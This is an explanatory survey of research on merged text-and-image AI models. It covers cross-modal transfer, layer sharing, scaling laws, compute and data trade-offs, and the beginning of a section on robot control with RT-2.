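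If training on other data improves image generation, but training on image generation does little for other tasks, then image generation should need only a small share of the training data. The researchers tested this with two models of 13.5 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. The first model's data was 50% text, 25% image understanding and 25% image generation. The second model's data was 70% text, 25% image understanding and 5% image generation. The second model followed prompts slightly better, scoring 0.482 against 0.467 on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear. It also averaged 43.1% on visual questions, against 41.4% for the first. Its images were marginally less realistic, at 5.23 against 5.13 on a measure of distance from real photographs. Because the text share rose as the generation share fell, the comparison can't show which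 change helped with visual questions.

### Shared structure, or just useful practice?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a well-known explanation of why learning from text could help a model learn to see. A photograph of a dog on a beach and the sentence "a dog runs along the beach" both record the same event. To predict either kind of data well, a network has to capture some of the structure of the world that produced it, so large networks trained on different modalities should come to represent that world in similar ways. A language model would then already have organized its concepts in roughly the way a vision model needs.

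Huh and colleagues ran images through vision networks and their captions through language networks, then checked how much each image's nearest neighbours overlapped with its caption's. The overlap grew as the language models became more capable, but it was still low, around 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. They leave open whether this score reflects real convergence obscured by noise or only weak similarity.

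Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common measures of similarity between networks rise with network size, whether or not the networks have anything in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. That leaves a narrower hypothesis, that text and vision models group items into similar neighbourhoods without sharing an overall geometry.

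*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* cites the Platonic hypothesis in support of its finding that text helps vision, but one of the paper's own experiments suggests a different explanation. The researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens each of web text and images, and varied only how complicated the images were. From simplest to most complicated, the images were rectangles of a single colour, stripes and checkerboards, random noise, rendered text, photographs of signs and posters, video, and ordinary photographs. For each kind, they compared the model's perplexity on web text with that of a model trained on the text alone.

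Images with almost no meaningful content improved the model's language, while informative ones made it slightly worse. Perplexity fell by 0.211 with single-colour rectangles and by 0.183 with random noise, but rose by 0.052 with video and by 0.075 with ordinary photographs.

The reverse experiment kept the photographs and varied the text. Real web text lowered the loss for generating images. Strings in which each "word" was one letter repeated a few times lowered it more, by 0.0153 for images with captions and 0.0168 for images without.

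The researchers conclude that modalities help each other, but that difficult data of both kinds competes for the network's capacity, and with realistic data this competition cancels the benefit. This fits the results but doesn't explain why the modalities help each other. The Platonic hypothesis can't explain the benefit from very simple data, because a blue rectangle contains no information about grammar and a string of repeated letters contains none about dogs or beaches. A very easy second task may just make the shared layers easier to train, which would be useful but very different from learning about the world through two senses.

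The effects are also small. Models of the same size in the paper's longer runs have perplexities between about 15.5 and 19.3, so a change of 0.2 is roughly 1%. Every run used the same random seed, which makes the comparisons repeatable but doesn't show how much the results would vary with another seed. Video made text slightly better in Tong and colleagues' study and slightly worse in this one. The studies used different clips and amounts of training, so they may both be right, but differences this small are poor evidence of help or harm. The safest reading is that images barely affect a model's text when each modality has its own feed-forward layers.

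### Which layers to share

That condition about feed-forward layers matters a lot. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* trained models that differed only in which parts text and images shared, and compared each with models trained on one modality. It used the easy data from the complexity experiment, single-colour images and repeated letters, because the differences between designs would be clearest there.

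When text and images shared every part of the model, results for both got worse, with perplexity rising by 0.272 and the image loss by 0.0537. When each modality had its own feed-forward layers but they still shared attention, both improved instead, with perplexity falling by 0.211 and the image loss by 0.0168. Separating attention as well reduced these gains to 0.045 and 0.0064. Giving each modality its own final normalisation, which rescales the vectors before the output, also reduced the gains. With all of these parts separated, the results were nearly the same as for two independent models, as expected.

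A plausible reason is that training on one modality is most likely to overwrite what the model learned from the other in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. Separating attention, however, removes the route by which one modality could help the other.

Tong and colleagues found the same thing with realistic data, which matters because results on single-colour rectangles may not hold for real photographs. Replacing shared feed-forward layers with separate ones lowered perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 and slightly improved the images. This drop in perplexity is about four times the largest gain that text got from any kind of image in the complexity experiment. Text and images therefore do compete for capacity, but a designer can avoid much of this competition by using some extra memory.

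The size of the gain also depends on how images enter the model. In the experiment with single-colour images, perplexity fell by 0.266 when the model received raw pixels, but by only 0.024 when it used one encoder for understanding images and another for generating them.

### Teaching a concept in one direction only

With real photographs and captions, it is hard to tell what a model has learned from which task. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* provides a cleaner test, using about a million simple three-dimensional scenes, each with one to seven objects such as a red cube or a green cylinder. A program generated the scenes, so the researchers knew exactly what each one contained. They turned each scene into three kinds of training material: a caption to draw from, an image to describe, and an image with questions to answer.

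The researchers then removed one concept from either the drawing tasks or the description and question-answering tasks. In one run, the model never had to draw anything yellow during training, but it still described yellow objects and answered questions about them. The researchers then tested whether it could draw a yellow cube. In the reverse run, the model drew yellow objects but never described them or answered questions about them. A control model trained without the concept in either set of tasks showed how often a model succeeds by luck. They tested colours, shapes, spatial relations such as "front-left", size, and the number of objects.

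Colour and shape did not transfer in either direction. A model that could answer questions about yellow objects was no better than the control model at drawing them, and a model that had drawn yellow objects could not answer questions about them.

Spatial relations, size and number did transfer, but mostly one way. Models that learned these concepts only through descriptions and questions drew them more accurately than the control. Those that learned them only by drawing did no better than the control on questions about relations and size, and slightly better on questions about number. That small gain is doubtful because, with about 100 test items per concept, chance alone can move a score by about five points.

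A possible explanation is that a model has to learn the link between the word "yellow" and a particular appearance separately for each task, but can draw "four objects" by combining things it already knows how to draw. The researchers' related explanation is that answering questions requires only abstract features, which are too sparse to guide a model in drawing exact colours and outlines.

A follow-up experiment complicates the result for colour and shape. The researchers put the missing concept back and trained each model for another 2,000 steps. Models that had already drawn a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than the control, with accuracy averaging 13 to 27 percentage points higher across tests taken every 200 steps. Having only answered questions about a colour did not help models learn to draw it, and for shapes it helped only a little.

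So training on image generation had left something useful in the network that an ordinary test didn't reveal. A study that measures understanding straight after this training could easily report no transfer when there was some.

### Does drawing help a model see?

The most disputed question in this area is whether learning to generate images helps a model understand them. Many people working on unified models hope it does, because drawing a bicycle requires knowing how the pedals connect to the wheel, while recognising one doesn't. The published results appear to conflict.

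The largest comparison of existing models, *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), has discouraging results. It uses 3,000 questions that drawing should help answer, including geometry problems, mazes, optical illusions and sliding puzzles. It compares each unified model's score with that of a base model, a similar model that can interpret images but can't produce them. Of the 17 unified models with a score for answering directly, 13 did worse than their base models. Two of the 13 have identical scores in every category, which looks like a copying error, but without them 11 of 15 still did worse.

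Typical losses were between one and five percentage points. MammothModa2 lost the most, scoring 30.0% against 37.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was built on. Its geometry score fell from 39% to zero, while its chart score was slightly better than its base model's. A score of exactly zero suggests a more specific problem than a general loss of understanding, perhaps with the form of its answers.

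Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between the understanding and generation objectives. They reject the explanation that the models forgot what their base models knew, because developers had kept training them on large amounts of understanding data. That argument is weak because the later data may have been worse than the data used to train the base models. Isolating the effect of generation training would require a third model, given the same further training on understanding but not trained on generation.

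The pairs are also unevenly matched. BAGEL, one of the four models that gained, started from a language model that couldn't process images, so the researchers compared it with LLaVA-OneVision, a vision model from a different group. OneCAT-3B scored 3.3 points lower than a base model with 7 billion parameters, apparently more than twice its size.

*LongCat-Next*, a paper from Meituan, is more optimistic, claiming that predicting words and image codes with the same objective largely resolves the conflict between understanding and generation. On 21 tests of visual understanding, Meituan's model beat Qwen3-VL-A3B, a specialised vision model, on 11 and lost on 10. It was well ahead on reasoning about scientific charts (60.1 against 48.9) and behind on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images (70.6 against 74.2). These results show that a model can generate images and still compete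 with a good specialist. But a different company built the specialist from different data, so the comparison doesn't show how learning to generate images affected understanding.

*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* includes the third model missing from Wen and colleagues' comparison. The researchers, from Nanyang Technological University and SenseTime, trained copies of one small language model on understanding alone, on generation alone, or on both. The joint model was trained on as much understanding data as the first model and as much generation data as the second, so any difference in understanding between it and the understanding-only model must come from the added generation training.

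The effect of joint training depended on the architecture. When all tokens went through the language model's own layers, joint training raised the average for spatial and detailed visual questions from 60.7 to 61.8 but made the drawings worse. When all image tokens went through a separate network that started from random parameters, joint training lowered the score for reading documents and charts from 66.8 to 62.1 but raised accuracy in following drawing prompts from 57.6 to 63.5. In each case, the shared layers seem to have adapted mainly to one task.

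A third design, which like SenseNova-U1 has separate parameters for the images it is generating, avoided both losses. Its document-reading score stayed at 72.1, about the same as with training on understanding alone, and it scored 62.4 on spatial questions and 64.0 on drawing. Its training also included restoring partly hidden images, so the architecture may not be the only reason for these results.

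Some models may not need this separation. In the mixture of experts that Tong and colleagues trained from scratch, the router could send describing images and generating them to different experts, but it sent both to nearly the same ones. The model also used one pretrained encoder for both tasks, which may have reduced the conflict between them.

The clearest benefits came when drawing and understanding needed the same knowledge. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy* added drawing and editing geometric diagrams to a model's training on geometry problems, which raised its score on one problem set, Geometry3K, from 59.9 to 65.4. A control model trained to describe the same diagrams in words instead scored 63.6, so about two thirds of the improvement came from seeing more geometry and one third from drawing it. On another set of geometry problems, describing the diagrams worked slightly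 better than drawing them. On MathVerse, a broader test of mathematics with diagrams, drawing raised the score from 60.1 to 63.2, while describing lowered it to 59.1.

The result was similar for icons, which can be stored as short programs that place each line and curve. Training one model both to write this code from an image and to draw the image from the code raised its score for writing code by about one point, to 81.7, and for drawing by six, to 86.5. The researchers also added tasks involving three-dimensional space, such as drawing a room from a new position or filling in a missing frame of a video. With these tasks, the model's average over nine tests of spatial understanding rose from 57.2 to 59.0, and it drew the missing frames more accurately.

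These results conflict less than they appear to, because the benefit seems to depend on the task. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used general stock photographs and standard visual questions, and found that generation made no clear difference. In the synergy study, results on general questions were mixed. When all tokens passed through the language model's layers, joint training raised one general benchmark from 52.2 to 55.8 and lowered another from 71.4 to 69.6. The gains came from tasks involving geometry, icons and space. Even in Wen and colleagues' tests, several models did better than their base models on spatial tasks. On a selection of spatial tasks and illusions, Show-o2 scored 22.4%, compared with 17.4% for its base.

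Researchers still disagree about why so many released models understand images less well than their base models. The controlled experiments suggest that a poor choice of shared layers or weaker training data could cause this. They give little reason to think that a model must lose understanding because it can generate images.

A model could also draw while it thinks, as a person sketches a diagram. Wen and colleagues asked models to draw a helpful image before answering. BAGEL's score rose from 2% to 28% on mazes and from 1% to 20% on sliding puzzles, but Ovis-U1's score on sliding puzzles fell from 33% to below 1%. Overall, the sketches hurt most models more than they helped, because a wrong sketch misleads the model that drew it. This could change as models learn to draw more accurately.

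One network can also outperform two when a task needs both skills at once. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy* tested image edits that require reasoning, such as working out what a scene will look like later. A single model that did both the reasoning and the drawing scored 18.9 on one benchmark and 68.3 on another. A pipeline of two models, one to write an instruction and one to carry it out, scored 16.7 and 66.5. All the models started from the same parameters and learned from the same examples. The single model's advantage was small, and the pipeline did better on edits that required logic.

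### Text reasoning in deployed models

The strongest claim for merging is that learning from images would make a model reason better even when no image is involved. People sometimes cite GPT-4's exam results as early evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores with and without vision for many exams. On the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, GPT-4 scored 163 out of 170 with vision and 157 without. On the bar exam for lawyers, it scored 298 out of 400 either way. In American mathematics competitions, it scored higher with vision on the AMC 12 (60 versus 48 out of 150) but lower on the AMC 10 (30 versus 36).

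These differences are weak evidence about reasoning. Some exam questions contain graphs or diagrams, and a model without vision got only a placeholder for each image. A model with vision may have scored better only because it could see the whole question. The bar exam is a more relevant comparison because it is almost entirely text, and vision made no difference to scores on it.

A proper test would compare two models on questions without images, where the only difference between the models is that one was trained on images. Developers of large models come closest to this when they compare a multimodal model with a text-only model from the same family. Alibaba's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* claims that the model is on a par with its text-only counterpart. Parity is an achievement, since earlier multimodal models often lost some of their skill with text. But it doesn't show that training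 on images improved the model's skill with text, and the claim comes from the model's developers. If the Qwen team mixed as much text into the multimodal training as it did for the later Qwen3.8-Omni, the extra text may also have offset a small loss caused by the other modalities.

The evidence for *LongCat-Next* is weaker. Meituan's team says the model keeps its language ability, and compares its text scores with those of models from other companies. LongCat-Next solved 43% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 37.6% for Qwen3-Next, a larger text model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 84.0%, compared with 89.3% for Qwen3-Next. These differences could come from any part of the training. The table of text results leaves out the informative comparison, which is with LongCat-Flash-Lite, the language model the team started from.

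The controlled studies don't fill this gap, because their models are small and their text tests measure prediction and fairly simple question answering. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* suggests that a much larger model might use image generation as an internal simulator of the physical world, which could help it reason in ways that a model of 13.5 billion parameters can't show, but this is still a conjecture. In the experiments so far, training on text has improved models' performance with images much more than training on images has improved their performance with text.

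## What does a merged model cost in compute and data compared with separate ones?

A company that wants to handle both text and images can train a model for each or a single model for both. The single model needs less compute and data in total if learning one modality reduces the training needed for the other, and more if learning one makes the other harder to learn. Researchers estimate these effects with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs and used to predict the error of larger ones.

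### How to divide a training budget

Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the output and four to work out the adjustments. A model with N parameters and D training tokens therefore needs a total compute of

C ≈ 6ND

With 10²¹ operations, a developer can train a model of 1.5 billion parameters on about 111 billion tokens, or one of 3 billion on half as many. The best size is between a very small model, which can't store much of what the data contains, and a very large one, which uses up the compute before it has seen enough data.

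To find it, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, used a formula that other researchers had developed for text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Replacing D with C/6N and looking for the N with the lowest loss gives

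N_opt ∝ C^a, where a = β/(α + β)

D_opt ∝ C^b, where b = α/(α + β)

The two exponents add up to 1. If both are 0.5, the best model for a compute budget 100 times larger is 10 times larger and trained on 10 times as much data. If a is 0.37 and b is 0.63, the best model for that budget is 5.5 times larger and trained on 18 times as much data.

A more direct method is to choose a compute budget, train models of several sizes with that budget, plot their loss against size, and find the size with the lowest loss. Repeating this with larger budgets shows how quickly the best size grows with compute.

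### Do images need more data than text?

Tong and colleagues used the direct method on their unified models and fitted separate exponents for text and images. In dense models, which use all the parameters available to a modality for each of its tokens, they found a ≈ 0.47 and b ≈ 0.53 for text, and a ≈ 0.37 and b ≈ 0.63 for images. So as the budget grows, more of it should go to data for images than for text.

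This is a problem for a single network because it has only one size. Since N grows as C^a and D as C^b, the best amount of data for a model of size N grows as N^(b/a). For text, b/a is 0.53/0.47, or 1.13, and for images it is 0.63/0.37, or 1.70. The ratio of image data to text data should therefore grow as about N^0.57. It would be 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at a trillion. A developer would have to give the network too few images or spend far more on text than text alone would justify. Tong and colleagues calculate that a trillion-parameter model would need more data and compute for images than developers now spend on training language models.

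A mixture of experts makes the problem smaller, because a developer can add experts without adding computation per token. Tong and colleagues gave their sparse models 16 times as many experts as each token used. Text benefits more than images from a larger network, and the extra experts provide much of that size, so additional compute is better used to train on more text. The data exponent for text rose from 0.53 to 0.59 (with a at 0.41), while the one for images rose only from 0.63 to 0.64 (with a at 0.36). With these exponents, and with N now counting only the parameters that each token uses, the ratio of image data to text data grows as about N^0.34. It would be about 5 times higher at 100 billion active parameters than at 1 billion, and 10 times higher at a trillion.

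Shukor and colleagues found a similar shift. Their dense models had a = 0.53 and b = 0.47, and their sparse ones had a = 0.36 and b = 0.66. But the extra experts take up memory. In one series by Tong and colleagues, results for both text and images kept improving as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,008. Computation per token stayed almost constant, but the model grew from 2.3 billion to 51 billion parameters.

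*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong) and *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026, mainly at universities in Canada and Switzerland) also report fitted exponents for sparse models. The shift towards data in sparse models therefore has support from two studies, while there is much less support for the claim that images need more data than text.

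| Study | Network | Text (a, b) | Images (a, b) | What the image loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | dense | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.37, 0.63 | removing noise from images |
| Tong and colleagues | sparse | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.36, 0.64 | removing noise from images |
| Shukor and colleagues | dense | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.52, 0.48 | predicting captions |
| Wu and colleagues | sparse | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.62 to 0.69, 0.31 to 0.38 | predicting text that accompanies images |
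| Khandelwal and colleagues | sparse | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | predicting image codes and captions |

With Khandelwal and colleagues' exponents, the ratio of image data to text data would not grow at all. The image columns aren't strictly comparable, because predicting captions is a different task from generating images. Perhaps only image generation by removing noise needs so much data. But the text columns differ too, with the exponent *a* ranging from 0.41 to 0.65, so the exponents clearly depend on details of the set-up. They also depend on the fitting method. In a follow-up study, *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied two standard methods to the same training runs and got *a* = 0.65 for text with one and 0.58 with the other. That difference of 0.07 is not much smaller than the gap of 0.10 from which Tong and colleagues derive their factor of 51. A trillion-parameter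 model would also need far more than the 10²¹ operations at which Tong and colleagues compared their models. The factors of 14 and 51 are best read as an illustration of how a small difference in exponents adds up.

### One model or two

Tong and colleagues also compared their unified models with models trained on only one modality. At 10²¹ operations, the dense unified model reached a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for a text-only model. Its images scored 39.3 on a measure of distance from real photographs, against 41.5 for a model trained only to generate images from captions. Lower is better on both measures. The dense unified model also followed long prompts a little better. The sparse unified model was slightly worse than its text-only counterpart on text, with a perplexity of 12.3 against 12.0, and slightly better than its image-only counterpart on images, with a score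 of 39.2 against 39.8.

The compute comparison depends on how Tong and colleagues counted the 10²¹ operations, which they don't specify in their paper. If each model used 10²¹ operations in total, the unified model did both jobs with half the compute of the two separate models combined. If the unified model used 10²¹ operations for each modality, it used as much compute as the two separate models combined.

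The second reading is much more plausible. Suppose the totals were equal and the unified model spent half of its compute on text. In Shukor and colleagues' fit for text, loss is proportional to C^−0.042, so halving the compute raises the loss by about 3%. That would raise perplexity from 13.6 to about 14.7, yet the unified model scored 13.3. Training on images would have had to make up the whole difference, but in Tong and colleagues' other experiments, adding images to a fixed amount of text hardly changed perplexity. Those experiments can't show a saving either, because they gave the models the same amount of text, and in the longest runs the unified models trained on twice as many total tokens as the text-only model.

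Wu and colleagues trained sparse models on up to 250 billion tokens of text, and added captioned images and illustrated documents amounting to 10%, 20% or 30% of the text. They estimated that, to predict ordinary text as well as a text-only model, a mixed model needs 4.7% more total compute with 10% added data, 9.8% more with 20% and 16.9% more with 30%.

If the added data had neither helped nor harmed performance on text, the models would have needed 10%, 20% and 30% more compute. They needed less than that, so mixing somewhat reduced the compute needed for text itself. The ratios of the actual total to the total without any help are 0.952 (1.047/1.10), 0.915 and 0.899. If a company would otherwise have spent the same amount of compute on a separate image model, merging would save it between 5% and 10% of the total. These figures leave out a further advantage of merging, which is that a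 separate image model of that size would be poor because it would have to learn language from captions alone. They also leave out the compute needed to learn to generate images, since the models only produce text. The figures assume that the developer can choose the best model size for each mixture, and they come from models with at most 3 billion active parameters.

*More Than Seeing* found that training on images made almost no difference to a model's loss on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received identical blank vectors in their place. Everything else was the same, including the captions, data order and sequence lengths. Across model sizes and budgets, the difference in loss ranged from −0.095% to +0.128%, with an average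 close to zero.

The saving of 5% to 10% likely comes from the text around the images, since the images themselves can't explain it. Captions and illustrated documents contain sentences, and a text-only model could presumably have learned from those with less compute. Merging therefore seems to save almost no compute for predicting text.

Merging the models saves some memory. Tong and colleagues' standard unified model has 2.3 billion parameters, whereas two separate models with the same computation per token would have 3 billion in total.

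### Putting competition into the formula

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds a term to the single-modality scaling law for how much two modalities help or hinder each other. In this law, the harm from sharing a network's capacity shrinks as the network grows. Khandelwal and colleagues extend the law to three modalities, unequal amounts of data, and effects that differ by direction, so that images can harm sound more than sound harms images. They fitted it to 268 training runs with text, images and sound, on sparse models of up to 8.3 billion parameters.

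For a modality m, their law keeps the familiar form but replaces the number of parameters and tokens with effective numbers:

L_m = E_m + A_m/N_eff^α + B_m/D_eff^β

N_eff = N exp(c_m(1 − h_m))

D_eff = U_m φ(r_m) exp(Σ v_k→m h_k)

Here h_m is the modality's share of all training tokens, so 1 − h_m is the share of everything else. The coefficient c_m describes how much of the network the other data takes up. U_m is the number of distinct tokens available in the modality, and φ(r_m) corrects for going through them r_m times. The coefficient v_k→m is the effect of modality k on learning modality m, and is negative when the effect is harmful. The sum runs over all the other modalities. With only one modality and no repetition, both exponentials equal 1 and the law reduces to the ordinary one.

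The fitted values of c_m are −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for sound. A modality that makes up a tenth of the training data can therefore use about 66% of the network's parameters if it is text, 47% if it is images and only 19% if it is sound. Images and text interfere with each other's data about equally, with v at −0.56 for images on text and −0.58 for text on images. Images interfere more strongly with sound, at −0.80, while sound has no reliable effect on text or images. Adding speech to a model of text and images should therefore do little damage to the other two, but speech benefits much less from the network than it would from a model of its own.

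For a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that the images cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens, or 5% of the text. The formula for N_eff implies that text also loses the use of about 4% of the parameters. To compensate for both, the developer would need about 10% more compute for text. Processing the image tokens adds another tenth, bringing the total to about 21% more compute than for text alone. Wu and colleagues' figure for the same proportion of data is 4.7%.

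Wu and colleagues' models take in images but produce only text, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues' models also learn to produce images as a sequence of codes. A further fit by Khandelwal and colleagues, which separated describing images from producing them, suggests that producing them is the resource-intensive part. Text helped the model describe images (v = +0.40) but interfered with producing them (v = −0.72).

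That last result contradicts the experiments in which more text made models better at generating images. Part of the reason may be how much of the model the modalities share. Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate feed-forward layers in those experiments, while Khandelwal and colleagues found that text, images and sound all used the same experts in their models. The use of image codes may also matter, since the other experiments mostly used continuous vectors instead.

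The law predicts new runs well. Khandelwal and colleagues tested it on three runs they had not used for fitting, including one with a larger model of 12.6 billion parameters, and eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the measured ones. Some coefficients may still be unreliable, because different combinations of coefficients can give similar predictions. Khandelwal and colleagues present the law as a method for fitting one's own coefficients, which are likely to change with the tokenisers and the architecture.

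### Early fusion and early training

Most multimodal products use late fusion, which saves money because the developer can reuse an existing image encoder and language model. Shukor and colleagues, most of them at Apple, asked whether late fusion would still be the better design if the developer had to train every part. They trained 457 models from scratch, with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. This included the image encoders in the late-fusion models, which learned alongside the main transformer. All the models produced only text.

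Early fusion and late fusion performed about equally for the same compute (C). Loss fell in proportion to C^−0.0492 with early fusion and C^−0.0494 with late fusion. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, and the difference shrank as the models grew. Early fusion also needed fewer parameters for the same result, trained faster and used less memory. The best size for the main transformer grew as C^0.53 with early fusion and C^0.64 with late fusion, so the late-fusion models would need more and more compute to run.

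*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* concludes that models should combine text and images early, meaning early in training. The researchers, at Meta and Oxford, varied when images first appear in training and kept the network the same. Shukor and colleagues varied where in the network images join the text, and always trained on both from the start. By their definition, the standard network in the Meta and Oxford study is a form of late fusion, because it uses a pretrained image encoder. Both results can be true, because an image encoder may reduce performance only slightly, while adding images late in training reduces it more.

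The evidence on when to introduce images is weaker than it looks. In the main experiment, every model trained on a trillion tokens. One trained on equal amounts of text and images from the start, while the others trained on text alone for the first 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens before switching to the equal mixture. The later the images were introduced, the worse the model did on most questions about images and on all measures of image generation. Delaying images improved text performance a little, but delays beyond 600 billion tokens added almost nothing. However, the model that started with both trained on 500 billion image-related tokens, while the one that started images last trained on only 100 billion, so we would expect it to do worse on images for that reason alone.

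A second experiment controls for this. Each model received the same trillion tokens (half text, a quarter image descriptions and a quarter image generation), either all mixed together or in three consecutive stages, and the researchers tried all six orders of the stages. Mixing everything gave better results on visual tasks than any order, even when later stages included some data from earlier ones. This is good evidence against strict stages, in which a model can forget what it learned first, but few developers train that way. Alibaba's team, for instance, kept a large amount of text in the mixture when it added images and sound to Qwen3.8-Omni.

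In a third experiment, the researchers took language models that had trained on between 0 and 800 billion tokens and trained each on the same further 200 billion tokens of text and images. The feed-forward layers for images always started from random parameters. The longer a model had trained on text beforehand, the smaller the outputs of these layers were, and the less attention the model gave to the image when describing or drawing one. The researchers call this "vision laziness", and suggest that a strong language model can often guess from the text instead of learning to use the image. All the models trained on the same amount of image data, so this supports a real effect of timing. It doesn't show how much the effect reduces performance, because smaller outputs aren't necessarily less useful.

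Comparing the two approaches at equal total compute is also wrong for a company that already owns a good language model. The company can continue training that model on 200 billion tokens or start again with a trillion, which takes five times as much compute. Starting again may give better vision, but the improvement would have to be large to justify the extra compute.

Reusing a language model can make it worse at text if the new training data contains too little text. Khandelwal and colleagues continued training a text-only model on 50 billion more tokens. With 40 billion tokens of text and 5 billion each of images and sound, the loss on text stayed close to the prediction. With 10 billion of text and 20 billion each of images and sound, the loss rose sharply and didn't settle. The developer therefore has to keep using compute on text that the model has, in a sense, already learned.

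### Can images and video make up for a shortage of text?

Merging might help with data even if it saves no compute. Tong and colleagues argue that developers are running out of high-quality text and that the visual world offers an endless supply of visual data. They do not estimate how much text is left.

The supply of video is large when measured in tokens. With Tong and colleagues' settings, an hour of video comes to about 920,000 tokens, so sixteen million hours would provide about 15 trillion. Khandelwal and colleagues assume the same number of text tokens in an example of how to plan a large model.

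The number of visual tokens is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because smaller patches or a higher resolution produce more tokens from the same pictures. Video frames a second apart also tend to show nearly the same thing, whereas the next sentence of an article usually adds something new.

A better measure is how much text an image can replace. Wu and colleagues' compute figures allow a rough estimate for multimodal documents. At the lowest proportion of multimodal data, the mixed model used 0.952 units of compute on text and 0.095 on multimodal data to match one unit on text alone, so the multimodal training replaced about half as much text training (0.048 units). At the highest proportion, the rate fell to a little over a third. The blank-image experiment suggests that this benefit comes from the words in the documents. For predicting ordinary text, an image that takes up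 256 places in the sequence replaces approximately no text tokens. In Khandelwal and colleagues' models, which also had to generate images, the images made text prediction worse.

Good visual data can also run short. Image descriptions have to be accurate to be useful, and recordings of speech are scarcer still in public collections. One answer is to use the same data several times, which works fairly well for text: earlier research found little loss with up to four passes. Khandelwal and colleagues found that images wear out sooner. A second pass through the same images was worth 63% of a pass through new ones, a third 23% and a fifth only 3%. For sound, the third pass was worth 43% and the fifth 14%. Their formula for this is

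φ(r) = 1 + R(1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R))

where r is the number of passes and R is the greatest number of extra passes' worth of new data that repetition can ever provide. R is 1.00 for images and 1.76 for sound, so no amount of repetition makes a collection of images worth more than twice its size. The limit may be lower than it would be in a dense model, because sparse models also seem to tire of repeated text more quickly.

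In the blank-image experiment, Wu and colleagues found that models given the images were better at predicting the accompanying text, and that this advantage grew with compute. Without the images, the loss on that text was about 3.4% higher at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% higher at the largest. But the two kinds of model had almost the same average score on 15 tests of general language ability, including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge.

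The researchers also gave the models spatial problems described entirely in words. In the largest model, training with real images brought lasting gains in locating objects, finding a route and planning a series of moves. The gains were less consistent for spatial relations, geometry and common sense about physical objects.

A developer who runs out of text on law or chemistry therefore can't expect holiday videos to fill the gap. How much visual data to use depends on what the model is for. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of a model with 120 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, for which text, images and sound are equally important. According to their scaling law, the best mix leaves more than 5 trillion tokens of available text unused and repeats the images 2.6 times and the sound 5.3 times instead. The example is a hundred times larger than any run used to fit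 the law, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. If the only goal were to predict text, the best mix under the same law would contain no images, because both of its coefficients for the effect of images on text are negative.

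## Does merging help fields with little data of their own, such as robotics?

Training on images barely improves a model's prediction of ordinary text, but developers already have trillions of words to train it on. Fields with little data of their own have more to gain, and robotics is probably the clearest case. People upload photographs and writing every day but hardly any recordings of a robot's motor commands, so researchers have to make these themselves. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) used demonstrations that a Google team had spent 17 months collecting with 13 robots in an office kitchen. The start-up Physical Intelligence trained a 2025 model on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, whereas Alibaba's Qwen team trained one sound encoder on 40 million hours of audio.

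Robot recordings are also narrow, often covering one room, one set of objects or a few tasks (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023, *Open X-Embodiment*). Robotics researchers traditionally trained a separate model for each application, each robot and even each environment.

Web data contains pictures and descriptions of cups, but no motor commands. If training on web data helps a robot pick up a cup, the network must be combining what it learned from the web with what it learned from the robot.

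### How a language model comes to control a robot arm

A vision-language-action model starts as a pretrained model that takes in images and text and produces text. Engineers then train it on robot recordings until it can turn a camera image and an instruction into a movement. DeepMind's Gato also predicted robot actions as tokens, but it didn't start from a pretrained model.

RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, outputs eight whole numbers at each step. One indicates whether the task is finished, three give the change in the gripper's position, three give its rotation, and one gives how far it should open. Each number except the stop signal has 256 possible values. If the gripper could move up to 10 centimetres forward or backward in a step (an invented figure), one unit would be about 0.8 millimetres, and a forward movement of 3 centimetres would be encoded as 166.

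Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 on two base models and represented robot actions as tokens. One model already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, and in the other they reassigned the 256 least used tokens. The network needed no new parts, and training used the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The researchers kept captions and questions about images in the training mixture so that the model would not forget what it knew. When the model controls a robot, it can choose only valid action tokens.

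The largest RT-2 model has 55 billion parameters, far too many to run on a computer on board the robot. It ran in a data centre and sent between one and three commands a second over the network. A version with 5 billion parameters sent about five commands a second.

### What RT-2 gained from the web

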